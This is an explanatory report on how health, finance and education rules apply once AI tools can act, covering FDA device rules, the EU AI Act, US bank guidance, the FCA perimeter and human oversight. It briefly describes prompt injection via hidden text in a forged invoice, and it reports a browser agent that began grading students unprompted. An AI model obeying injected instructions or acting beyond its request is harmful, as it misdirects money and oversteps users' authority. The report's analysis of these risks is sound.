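# Sector rules for AI tools that begin to act: education, health and finance

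## What changes when a tool stops answering and starts acting

An agentic tool, or agent, is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps in other systems, such as paying a bill, ordering a test, submitting a form or changing a record. Many of the AI tools now used in schools, clinics and banks originally only produced text, which a person read before deciding what to do. Buyers and regulators therefore assessed them as sources of information, asking whether their answers were accurate and whether they kept personal data safe. Vendors are now giving these tools the ability to act, and customers and students are also bringing their own agents. The rules in all three sectors developed around actions taken by people, and it is not obvious how well they fit agents.

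The software that developers connect to AI models gives some measure of the shift. Much of it follows a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, which lets a model call an outside program to do things like read a calendar or send a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 of these programs into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the programs that change something rose from 27% to 65% of usage, measured by downloads. Stein could match only about a quarter of the programs to download figures. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads and education for 0.3%. The trend is real, but the figures mainly describe programmers and are only indirect evidence about teachers and bank customers.

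### What counts as an action

An action is a step that changes something outside the conversation, whether or not a person approves it first. Sending an email is an action, but drafting it is not. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a guidance page for teaching staff, uses nearly the same example, in which a chatbot writes the email while an agent can also send it and watch for replies. Looking up information is not an action either. The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum take this view in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) because many ordinary assistants already search live data.

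Engineers tend to define agents by how they work inside. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it ran in a loop, called outside tools, kept a memory of the task between steps or coordinated several roles. It excluded systems that only answer a single question. Under this definition, a diagnostic program that debates with itself for ten rounds and then prints a paragraph is an agent, even though it has taken no action outside the program. The definition suits a survey of techniques, but a regulator has more use for one based on effects, because the harm to a patient who receives the wrong drug does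 not depend on how many loops the system ran first.

Software that acts is much older than AI agents. A standing order moves money every month without supervision, but the customer has fixed the payee, amount and date, so the bank can predict every payment. An AI agent told to keep the household bills paid works out those details from whatever it finds in an inbox, so the bank can limit its actions but cannot list them in advance.

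Agents are harder to distinguish from drafting tools. A drafting tool prepares a payment or a prescription, and a person then carries it out under their own authority. An agent may also wait for approval, so the two can look identical on screen. The difference is whether the software itself can execute the action. If it can, approval is a setting that somebody can later switch off. But if a prescription can be released only with the physician's own signature, changing the tool's settings cannot bypass that requirement.

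The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An assistant can plan a few steps and propose the next one, but the user carries them out. An operator completes a bounded task from start to finish once the user has authorised it. The DRCF's example is software that submits an expense claim. The regulators placed most deployments in March 2026 at one of these two levels and described the top two as still largely theoretical. The small step from assistant to operator therefore matters most for sector rules at present.

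### The parties

The provider is the company that develops the tool and places it on the market. The deployer is the school, hospital or bank that uses the tool under its own authority. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses both terms in much the same sense. Often a different company built the underlying model, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake. The professional user is the teacher, nurse or bank employee who works with the tool. The person affected is whoever lives with the result, and may never have used the tool or known it existed.

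A personal agent is an outside tool that deals with an institution on behalf of a customer, patient or student, usually without any contract between the institution and the agent's provider. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers of major US banks giving their passwords to agents that the banks had never vetted. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), big banks let such agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Personal agents can also act inside university systems. In a demonstration that the University of Missouri System cites, David Wiley had OpenAI's agent log into Canvas, a widely used learning platform, where it checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

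### Three cases

Three invented cases, one from each sector, make the change easier to follow.

Suppose a bank has an assistant in its mobile app that explains balances, such as why the account is lower than last week or what a certain fee was for. Tools that stop well short of moving money are familiar in banking. *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the Cincinnati bank added AI to its app in June 2026 as a navigational aid that gets customers to the right place in fewer steps. Now suppose the hypothetical bank lets its assistant pay bills. The assistant reads each bill, chooses the account and the date, and sends the money. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports calls for safeguards, limits and oversight as agents gain this power.

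The clinical tool in the patient-record system used to find patients whose prescriptions were about to run out and suggest renewals to a physician. It now checks the latest test results and the patient's other drugs, issues the renewals itself, and sends them to the pharmacy. This case is ahead of common practice. Xu and colleagues found that research on healthcare agents still takes place mostly on benchmarks and in controlled evaluations, and that clinics have adopted agents more slowly than many other fields.

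On a learning platform, an assistant that used to explain assignments to students now changes due dates and posts grades. Stein lists a Canvas connector, used mainly in North America, that lets an agent grade students in bulk and upload course materials, and classes it as low-stakes. This classification is based on a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, so it reflects the occupation as a whole and is a poor guide to the stakes of any one grade. A student whose scholarship depends on that grade would probably rate the stakes higher.

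| | Bank assistant | Renewal tool | Course assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Explained balances | Suggested prescription renewals | Explained assignments |
| Now | Pays bills | Issues renewals | Changes due dates, posts grades |
| Deployer | Bank | Clinic or hospital | School or university |
| Professional user | Usually none; the customer uses it directly | Physician or nurse | Teacher |
| Persons affected | Customer, payee | Patient | Student, classmates |

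### What acting alters

While the renewal tool only made suggestions, a bad one could do no harm unless a physician approved it. Physicians rejected the obviously bad suggestions, often without recording that they had, so the clinic saw a tool that seemed to work, even though its good record was partly due to the physicians. Once the tool issues renewals itself, an error can take effect without anyone reviewing it, and the clinic finds out how well the software works alone. A deployer that extends a tool's powers because "it has never caused a problem" may be relying on corrections that the extension removes.

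An agent may also act without being asked. The University of Missouri System gives a second-hand report that Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, logged into Canvas and began grading and writing feedback unprompted. A chatbot that misunderstood its user in the same way would only have produced unwanted text.

Whether an action's effects can be undone depends less on the type of action than on what has happened since. A teacher can correct a posted grade in a minute, unless the transcript has already gone to an admissions office. A clinic can cancel a prescription renewal until the patient has taken the tablets. A bank may recover a payment from an honest payee but may never recover one from a fraudster.

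Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of an outside program by a model. Only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company could not see what review its customers carried out later. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where undoing a change is routine, while finance and the other smaller fields each made up no more than a few per cent. A bank whose agent does little except send money should expect a far higher share of irreversible actions.

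Errors also add up over steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% a step, 20 steps all succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If paying bills took 20 steps, something would go wrong for about 180 of every thousand customers. For all 20 steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. So a bank that tested its old assistant on single questions and found 99% of the answers correct has not learned much about how reliably an agent would pay bills.

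This calculation is a simplification. Agents check results as they go and can catch some of their own mistakes, which raises the true figure. But steps are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the amount on a bill at step two may carry out the remaining eighteen steps perfectly, using the wrong amount. The formula counts this as an ordinary failed run, although each later step has made the mistake harder to find. Speed also makes it harder to step in. The DRCF points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay faster than the user can follow.

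Actions also affect third parties. When the course assistant moves a deadline for one student, the others in the class have a grievance. When the bank assistant pays the wrong company, that company must return the money. Errors can also spread widely because many agents run on the same few models. A faulty model update could produce the same misjudgement about prescription renewals in every clinic that uses the tool, while a tired physician might misjudge a dozen in a morning. Stein warns of similar correlated failures in finance and critical infrastructure, and of agents withdrawing deposits simultaneously in a bank run, but notes that such structural risks are still mostly theoretical.

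Fraud against the software itself is less theoretical. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. If the model is a chatbot that explains balances, the result is a misleading answer or perhaps some leaked data. But a forged invoice with a line of hidden text might be enough to get money from an assistant that reads and pays incoming bills. Stein observes that an agent can carry out a malicious instruction only if it has a tool to do so. Choosing which tools to grant is therefore one of the deployer's more direct ways to limit the damage.

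### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes widely cited estimates of how long a task those models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Anthropic notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, was nearly five hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks. METR's November update,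 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Results on messier work are weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than what the two companies observed.

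For a bank or a clinic, an agent's success rate matters more than the length of the tasks it can complete. Nobody would let software pay bills if half the payments went wrong. METR does not publish a time horizon at a 99% success rate, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. A horizon of several hours is good evidence that an agent can do long, well-specified software work, but not that it can handle a clinic's prescriptions unsupervised.

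### The rules in each sector today

Health care rules apply mainly to products and professionals, and financial rules to firms, while education leaves much to each institution. In health care, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration may treat software as a medical device if its provider says it is meant to diagnose or treat, with duties that rise with the risk. Professional licensing determines who may prescribe. In finance, prudential supervisors check that a bank has enough capital and controls its operational risks, including those from suppliers, while conduct supervisors look at how it treats customers. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes, and it already covers firms that use agents. Education has the least law of the three. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)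 restricts whom a school may show a student's records to, and lets parents or adult students inspect them and seek corrections. Much of the rest, including who may set a grade or move a deadline, is left to institutional policy, such as the University of Missouri System's instruction not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent. The regulators in the DRCF agree that existing UK regimes cover agents, and that a firm remains responsible for complying with the law however autonomously its software operates.

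## When a new power to act changes a tool's legal status

A firm may remain responsible for whatever its software does, but its duties depend on how the law classifies that software. Legislators and regulators defined most of the classes before agents were common, based on a product's purpose, the kind of model inside it or the service a company sells. Giving a tool the power to act can therefore bring it under new rules or remove it from existing ones. The clinic's renewal tool probably becomes a medical device when it starts issuing prescriptions. If a bank replaces a forecasting model with an agent, the main US guidance on bank models may no longer apply. A company whose app only displayed people's bank accounts may need a new licence before the app can make payments from them.

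### Medical software that recommends, and medical software that acts

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device, and Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists what it took out, including administrative software for health care facilities, electronic patient records and programs that transfer or display certain data. Congress also exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide how to care for a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples:

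1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

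In its old form, the renewal tool could qualify because it read individual test results, which count as medical information, and suggested renewals to a physician who could look at the same results. The FDA would still have expected the provider to explain in plain language how it developed and tested the software, and to flag missing data in the output. In one of the guidance's examples, a program that ranks treatments for depression counts as a device only because it omits the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and does not show which studies best match the patient.

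The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient toward software that gives a single specific answer instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third criterion, but the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This benefits tools that recommend renewing a prescription, because they usually offer one option. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the change a more expansive reading of the exemption and find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The guidance contains no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate, so providers have to judge that for themselves.

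Even the lenient reading assumes that a professional makes the decision. In several of the FDA's examples of acceptable single recommendations, a professional is supposed to review, revise and finalise the output. Once the tool issues renewals itself, nobody receives a recommendation or reviews its basis before the patient gets the drug. The FDA also interprets the third criterion as excluding software meant to replace a professional's judgement. The criteria therefore strongly suggest that a tool that acts falls outside the exemption. This is an inference, because none of the FDA's examples has software ordering a test or writing a prescription.

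A provider would do better to argue that the tool is administrative. If a physician has already authorised a year of refills and the software only sends each one to the pharmacy on time, it moves data and makes no clinical decision. The tool in the example, however, checks test results and other drugs before deciding whether to renew. Those checks make it safer but also much more likely to be a device.

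An AI tool that becomes a medical device can still be sold. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, most of them through the 510(k) process, in which the provider shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that none of them appeared to use generative AI. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that the agency cleared a product from the company UpDoc in December 2025. In that product, a language model conducts the conversation on top of a fixed protocol, and a clinician supervises. The two accounts may differ because the product is only partly generative. If Innolitics is right, a narrow and supervised version of the renewal tool could plausibly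 be cleared through the existing process. Clearance would not settle whether the software may prescribe, since that depends on state licensing law.

### Whether a provider can plan the change in advance

Providers update AI devices often, and a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. In 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. A provider describes future changes when it applies for authorisation, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the provider can later make those changes without applying again. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. A provider that departs from its plan risks making the device illegal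 to sell.

A provider whose tool began as exempt decision support cannot use such a plan to let the tool issue renewals itself later. The provider never applied to the FDA, so it has no authorisation to attach a plan to. Its first application would have to be for the version that acts.

A provider whose tool was a device from the start has a different problem, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan can cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but it cannot cover adding a new prediction or turning a skin-lesion tool for clinicians into one for patients. If changing who reads the output is too large a step, removing the reader altogether is probably too large as well. FDA gave a reason for such limits in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined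 Change Control Plan* (2024), the version that the 2025 guidance replaced. The agency expected most changes to a device's uses to be hard to assess for safety in advance.

A plan becomes more useful once the acting version has its own authorisation. The provider could then plan to retrain the model on more patients or accept results from another laboratory's system. But extending automatic renewal from blood pressure tablets to opioids would almost certainly need a new application.

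### A sliding scale for medical AI

Under the exemption, software is either inside or outside the device rules. For generative AI that counts as a device, the FDA has suggested a more gradual approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper with no legal force. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the approach's two axes. The first is whether a function gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a professional's supervision or acts fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

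On this scale, a recommendation can deserve more scrutiny than an action. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on adjusting insulin high on the grid, although it is only information. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke. This ranking seems sensible. It also means the renewal tool would have no single position on the grid, because renewing a hay fever tablet and renewing a blood thinner are the same action with very different consequences.

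The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects to using them to decide a product's legal class. The Chamber, the country's main business lobby, worries that companies would design their products around the boundaries instead of the risk. It also says that the line between giving information and directing an action is not obvious. The second complaint is fair, because many sentences fall between "some people with these symptoms go to hospital" and "go to hospital". The line between directing an action and taking one is much firmer, because a provider can check whether a tool has crossed it.

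For many developers, the most important question is when a function counts as a device at all. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the FDA's paper does not address this, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The FDA also proposes no separate framework for agents, though it asks whether they need extra evaluation. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional body for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. Until the FDA acts on them, providers have to work with the exemption and the change control plans.

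### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators left it out deliberately, so that the Act would not need rewriting as the technology changed. An agent easily meets the Act's general definition of an AI system, but the heavier duties depend on what the system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses. In education, these include deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive and monitoring tests for cheating. In finance, they include assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and pricing life and health insurance.

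Paying bills is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The bank's assistant could therefore gain the power to empty an account without becoming high-risk, while a credit-scoring program that only produces a score is high-risk from the start. Nannini and colleagues likewise class agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if the agents also assess creditworthiness. Other laws cover payments, so this is not necessarily a gap, but a bank cannot use the Act's classification to judge how dangerous an agent is.

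The power to act matters more for the exemption in Article 6(3). A system in one of the listed areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act lists four situations where this may apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, by using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behaviour, cannot use the exemption.

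In education, a tool's legal status depends more on who decides a grade than on who posts it. If a teacher marks a set of essays and the course assistant copies the marks into the gradebook, the assistant is acting, but the task is narrow and procedural, so its provider could reasonably claim the exemption. If the assistant sorts unmarked essays by topic, that is preparatory work. If it marks the essays and posts the results, it is evaluating learning outcomes and no exemption fits. The case is harder when the assistant proposes a mark and the teacher confirms it. A provider might call this preparatory work, but a proposed mark is likely to influence the final one, and the assistant may well be profiling the students anyway.

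Providers must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Giving a grading assistant the power to change admissions decisions would clearly be a substantial modification. Agents can also start behaving differently without any update, for instance by combining their tools in a way nobody foresaw. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if such changes in its behavior cannot be traced. No court or regulator has yet tested this interpretation. They also note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

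A deployer can become a provider without writing any code. If a school takes a general assistant that is not high-risk and uses it to grade examinations, it has changed the system's intended purpose, and Article 25 treats the school as the provider of a high-risk system. The school must then manage the risks, write the technical documentation and see to the conformity assessment. The same happens to a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. The original provider must normally help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Few schools could carry out these duties, and many would probably not realise they had taken them on.

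None of the high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider sells a grading assistant in early 2027 and gives it the power to post its own grades in 2028, that update may therefore make the duties apply.

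### Bank models that drop out of the guidance

Since 2011, American bank supervisors have published guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new version in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. The new guidance covers how banks should develop, test, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those from vendors. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

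A bank might use a statistical model to forecast each customer's balance. The model fits the agencies' definition, a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. If the bank replaces it with an agent that reads the account, predicts the balance and pays the bills on the best day, the guidance no longer applies, even though the agent can do more harm than the forecast could. If the agent calls the old model as one of its tools, the old model presumably stays within scope, but the OCC's bulletin does not cover how to treat the combination. The bank's assistant in the earlier example may have been outside the new guidance even before the update let it make payments, if it used generative AI to explain balances.

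Falling outside this guidance has a limited effect, because the OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The practical effect is probably felt inside the bank. A risk manager who wants to delay an agent until someone has validated it can no longer cite a supervisory document that covers it, because the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance, which had no such exclusion, at the same time. The bank can still apply the same principles voluntarily.

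Laws that do not depend on the type of model still apply. A bank must operate safely and soundly, watch for money laundering under the Bank Secrecy Act, and deal with errors and unauthorised transfers under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If an agent refuses someone a loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still entitles that person to the reasons. But these laws mostly set out what a bank must achieve and contain little about how to test an agent beforehand, which the model guidance covers for older models. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

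### The licensing line in Britain

In Britain, the question is often whether a company needs a regulator's authorisation at all. The line between activities that need it and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter. On 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority explained how the perimeter applies to agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The activities that may need authorisation include payment services, some information services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

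An app that shows customers all their bank accounts on one screen provides what UK payments law calls an account information service. A start-up that offers only this service can register under relatively light conditions. If the app begins to pay bills from those accounts, it is initiating payments, and the company needs full authorisation. Finding a loan to cover a shortfall may be credit broking, and recommending a particular fund for spare cash may be financial advice. A customer who tells an agent to "sort out my money" could lead it to carry out several of these regulated activities in one afternoon, including some that the start-up never planned for.

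Adding bill payment to an assistant can be an ordinary product update for a bank, because the bank already has permission to provide payment services. A company without that permission may be running an unlicensed business if it adds the same feature, since the licence belongs to the firm and not to the software.

Albu reports that, according to the FCA, calling a company a technology provider does not remove its need for authorisation, and that Parliament sets the boundary for what must be authorised. The regulator also says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It concedes that the questions can be complex when a language model draws on personal context. General information about pensions is not advice, but it may come close to it once the model has the customer's age, salary and savings.

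Firms that are already authorised must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. A firm and its senior managers are just as responsible for a system they buy as for one they build. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information from their models and to back those disclaimers with safeguards. In its discussion paper, the FDA is more sceptical of disclaimers. According to Innolitics, the FDA's view is that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output any less directive.

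The most useful part of the FCA's approach may be that it accounts for how products change. The FCA warns that a product may fall outside the regulatory perimeter at launch and later move inside it, and it plans to keep assessing agentic services as they develop. But the guidance still relies on companies to notice when their products have entered the perimeter.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the renewal tool's provider releases an update that turns on automatic renewals in every clinic unless the clinic opts out. The law is fairly clear about the provider, because FDA regulations allow the agency to infer a product's intended use from its design and how the company sells it, as well as from its label. A provider that ships software to issue prescriptions would struggle to argue that it only intended to recommend them. The clinic's position is worse in practice, since it may learn about the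 change from a pharmacist. Contract terms on new features can help the clinic avoid this. If the provider had left the feature off and a clinic had switched it on, the provider would still be offering a product that can act.

Even a tool that only recommends may lose its exemption if a physician connects it to a patient's continuous glucose monitor. The FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information but repeated sensor readings as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns fails the first criterion for exemption. The provider is responsible for the change if it built or advertised the connection. It is much less clear who is responsible when the clinic set up the connection through a general-purpose connector, because the criteria depend on what the software is intended to do and the provider never intended this use.

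A new data source can make an agent far more dangerous without crossing any of the legal thresholds described here. If a customer links an email account to the bank's assistant, for example, the assistant's legal category probably does not change anywhere. But it now reads messages from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection.

In the third case, a physician approves forty suggested renewals one by one without reading them. Legally, the tool is still making recommendations, because the fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, not how a particular physician uses it. But the provider's design still matters. The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A provider that offered one button to approve all forty would struggle to claim that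 it intended physicians to review the basis for each. A similar problem arises in Europe when a teacher confirms every proposed grade without reading it, because a system that its provider classed as preparatory is then in effect grading the class.

### Purpose, capability and permissions

These cases go wrong in different ways because regulators can tie a rule to different facts about a tool, such as the purpose its provider declares, what the technology can do, or the permissions it has in a given school, clinic or bank.

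The FDA and the EU AI Act classify a tool mainly by its purpose. A regulator can examine that purpose before anyone uses the product, and the provider knows in advance which rules it must meet. But the provider writes the description, and has an incentive to write one that keeps the product just outside a more strictly regulated class. Purpose also works poorly for classifying general agents. "Helps users complete tasks on the web" describes a tool that could renew a prescription, apply for a loan or take a quiz, and the description would stay the same when a user first asked it to do any of these.

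A rule based on technical capability would be harder to evade with careful wording. But the same model may both explain a bank balance and pay the bills, and many current models could do either if connected to the right system. A regulator that treated every such model as a payment service would regulate nearly everything. This approach can also exclude too much. In their guidance on bank models, American agencies excluded a whole type of technology, which left out both a harmless program that summarises documents and an agent that moves money.

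Permissions are the closest guide to what a tool can actually do. A clinic can look up whether the renewal tool can write to the pharmacy's queue, and for which drugs. The FCA comes nearest to this approach when it advises technology companies to assess what their agents really do. But permissions vary between deployers and can change in minutes, so a regulator cannot approve them once before the product goes on sale. They can also be misleading, because an agent that may read a customer's inbox and open web pages has, in effect, permission to reset the customer's passwords. A rule based only on permissions would also miss a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong insulin dose, because it needs no permission to do so.

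| Change | Declared purpose | Technical capability | Actual permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider turns on an action by default | Noticed if the regulator looks beyond the label | Missed if the model could already act | Noticed |
| User connects a new data source | Often missed | Usually missed, since the model is the same | Noticed if the rule counts access to read data |
| Person approves without reading | Missed | Missed | Missed, since the software still needs a click |

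Purpose is probably still the best basis for deciding what a provider must prove before it sells a product, because nothing else is known so early. A change in permissions is a better signal that someone should check the classification again. Somebody has to grant a tool the power to pay, order, submit or change a record, and the deployer could ask at that point whether the tool's legal status has changed. Nannini and colleagues suggest something similar for providers, who they think should start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This check would miss the physician who approves forty renewals unread, because neither the tool's purpose nor its permissions have changed. To find that problem, the clinic would have to look at how long each approval took and how often the physician said no.

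## How much human oversight an action needs

Rules for agents usually rely on one of two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches, with the authority and the practical means to intervene. Either kind can be a formality, as when a physician approves forty prescription renewals without reading them. Whether it is a real safeguard depends on how much time the person has, what they can see and whether they can stop the action.

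### Time, information and the power to stop

A person in the loop mainly needs time. Forty renewals take 80 minutes at two minutes each. At ten seconds each they take under seven minutes, which leaves no time to open test results. A clinic that schedules ten minutes a day for approvals has in effect decided that its physicians will not read them. The physician also needs enough information to disagree, such as the latest results, the patient's other drugs and the tool's reasons for recommending renewal. The physician can stop a renewal because the software waits for an answer. But if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a busy physician will probably approve more than they should.

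A person on the loop has to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the action becomes irreversible. If a bank employee checks a dashboard every half hour and an instant payment reaches a fraudster in ten seconds, the employee can only prevent later payments. The bank could give the employee more time by holding payments to new payees until the evening. A prescription renewal already allows some time, because it can be reversed until the patient takes the first tablet.

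Someone who watches thousands of actions depends on alerts, which tend to flag unusual actions and miss errors that look ordinary. The watcher must be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, because an administrator who has to phone the vendor first can only observe. A check made after an action has taken full effect is an audit, which may protect later patients but comes too late to help the patient already affected.

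As people get used to an agent, they tend to move from approving each action to watching it work. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. This kind of oversight is sensible for writing software but would be risky for prescribing medication.

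### Grading actions by consequence

Careful review of every action would use up much of the time an agent saves, so a deployer has to decide which actions need it. The April guidance on model risk had left agents out, but on 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, gave American bank examiners a separate framework for judging such decisions. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the law previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary banking software. The OCC drafted it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

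The OCC (2026) groups sixteen components under six pillars:

- Purpose: which actions the agent may take.
- Risk: what follows if an output or action is wrong.
- Control: what prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human approval, data governance and cybersecurity.
- Oversight: who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience: how the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures.
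- Assurance: what evidence the bank has that its controls still work, from testing to internal audit.

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. Banks may classify a use by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by what the OCC calls "transfer of agency", roughly how much power to decide and act has passed from people to software. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether it can reverse the action, how autonomous the agent is, how wide its permissions are and how sensitive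 the data is. Operating volume also matters when choosing between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should also not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster still considers the framework a useful guide to what examiners may consider, so a bank whose agent moves money would be wise to prepare for questions about it.

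The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC wrote it for banks, but its factors also suit clinics and schools. The table applies them to two actions by each of the three example tools. The OCC has not graded these cases, and others might reasonably grade some of them differently.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
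| Pay the usual electricity bill | Small | Usually | On the loop, with a spending limit |
| Pay a large sum to a new payee | Large | Often not | Customer approves each payment |
| Renew a hay fever tablet | Usually small | Until the patient takes it | On the loop, with sampled review |
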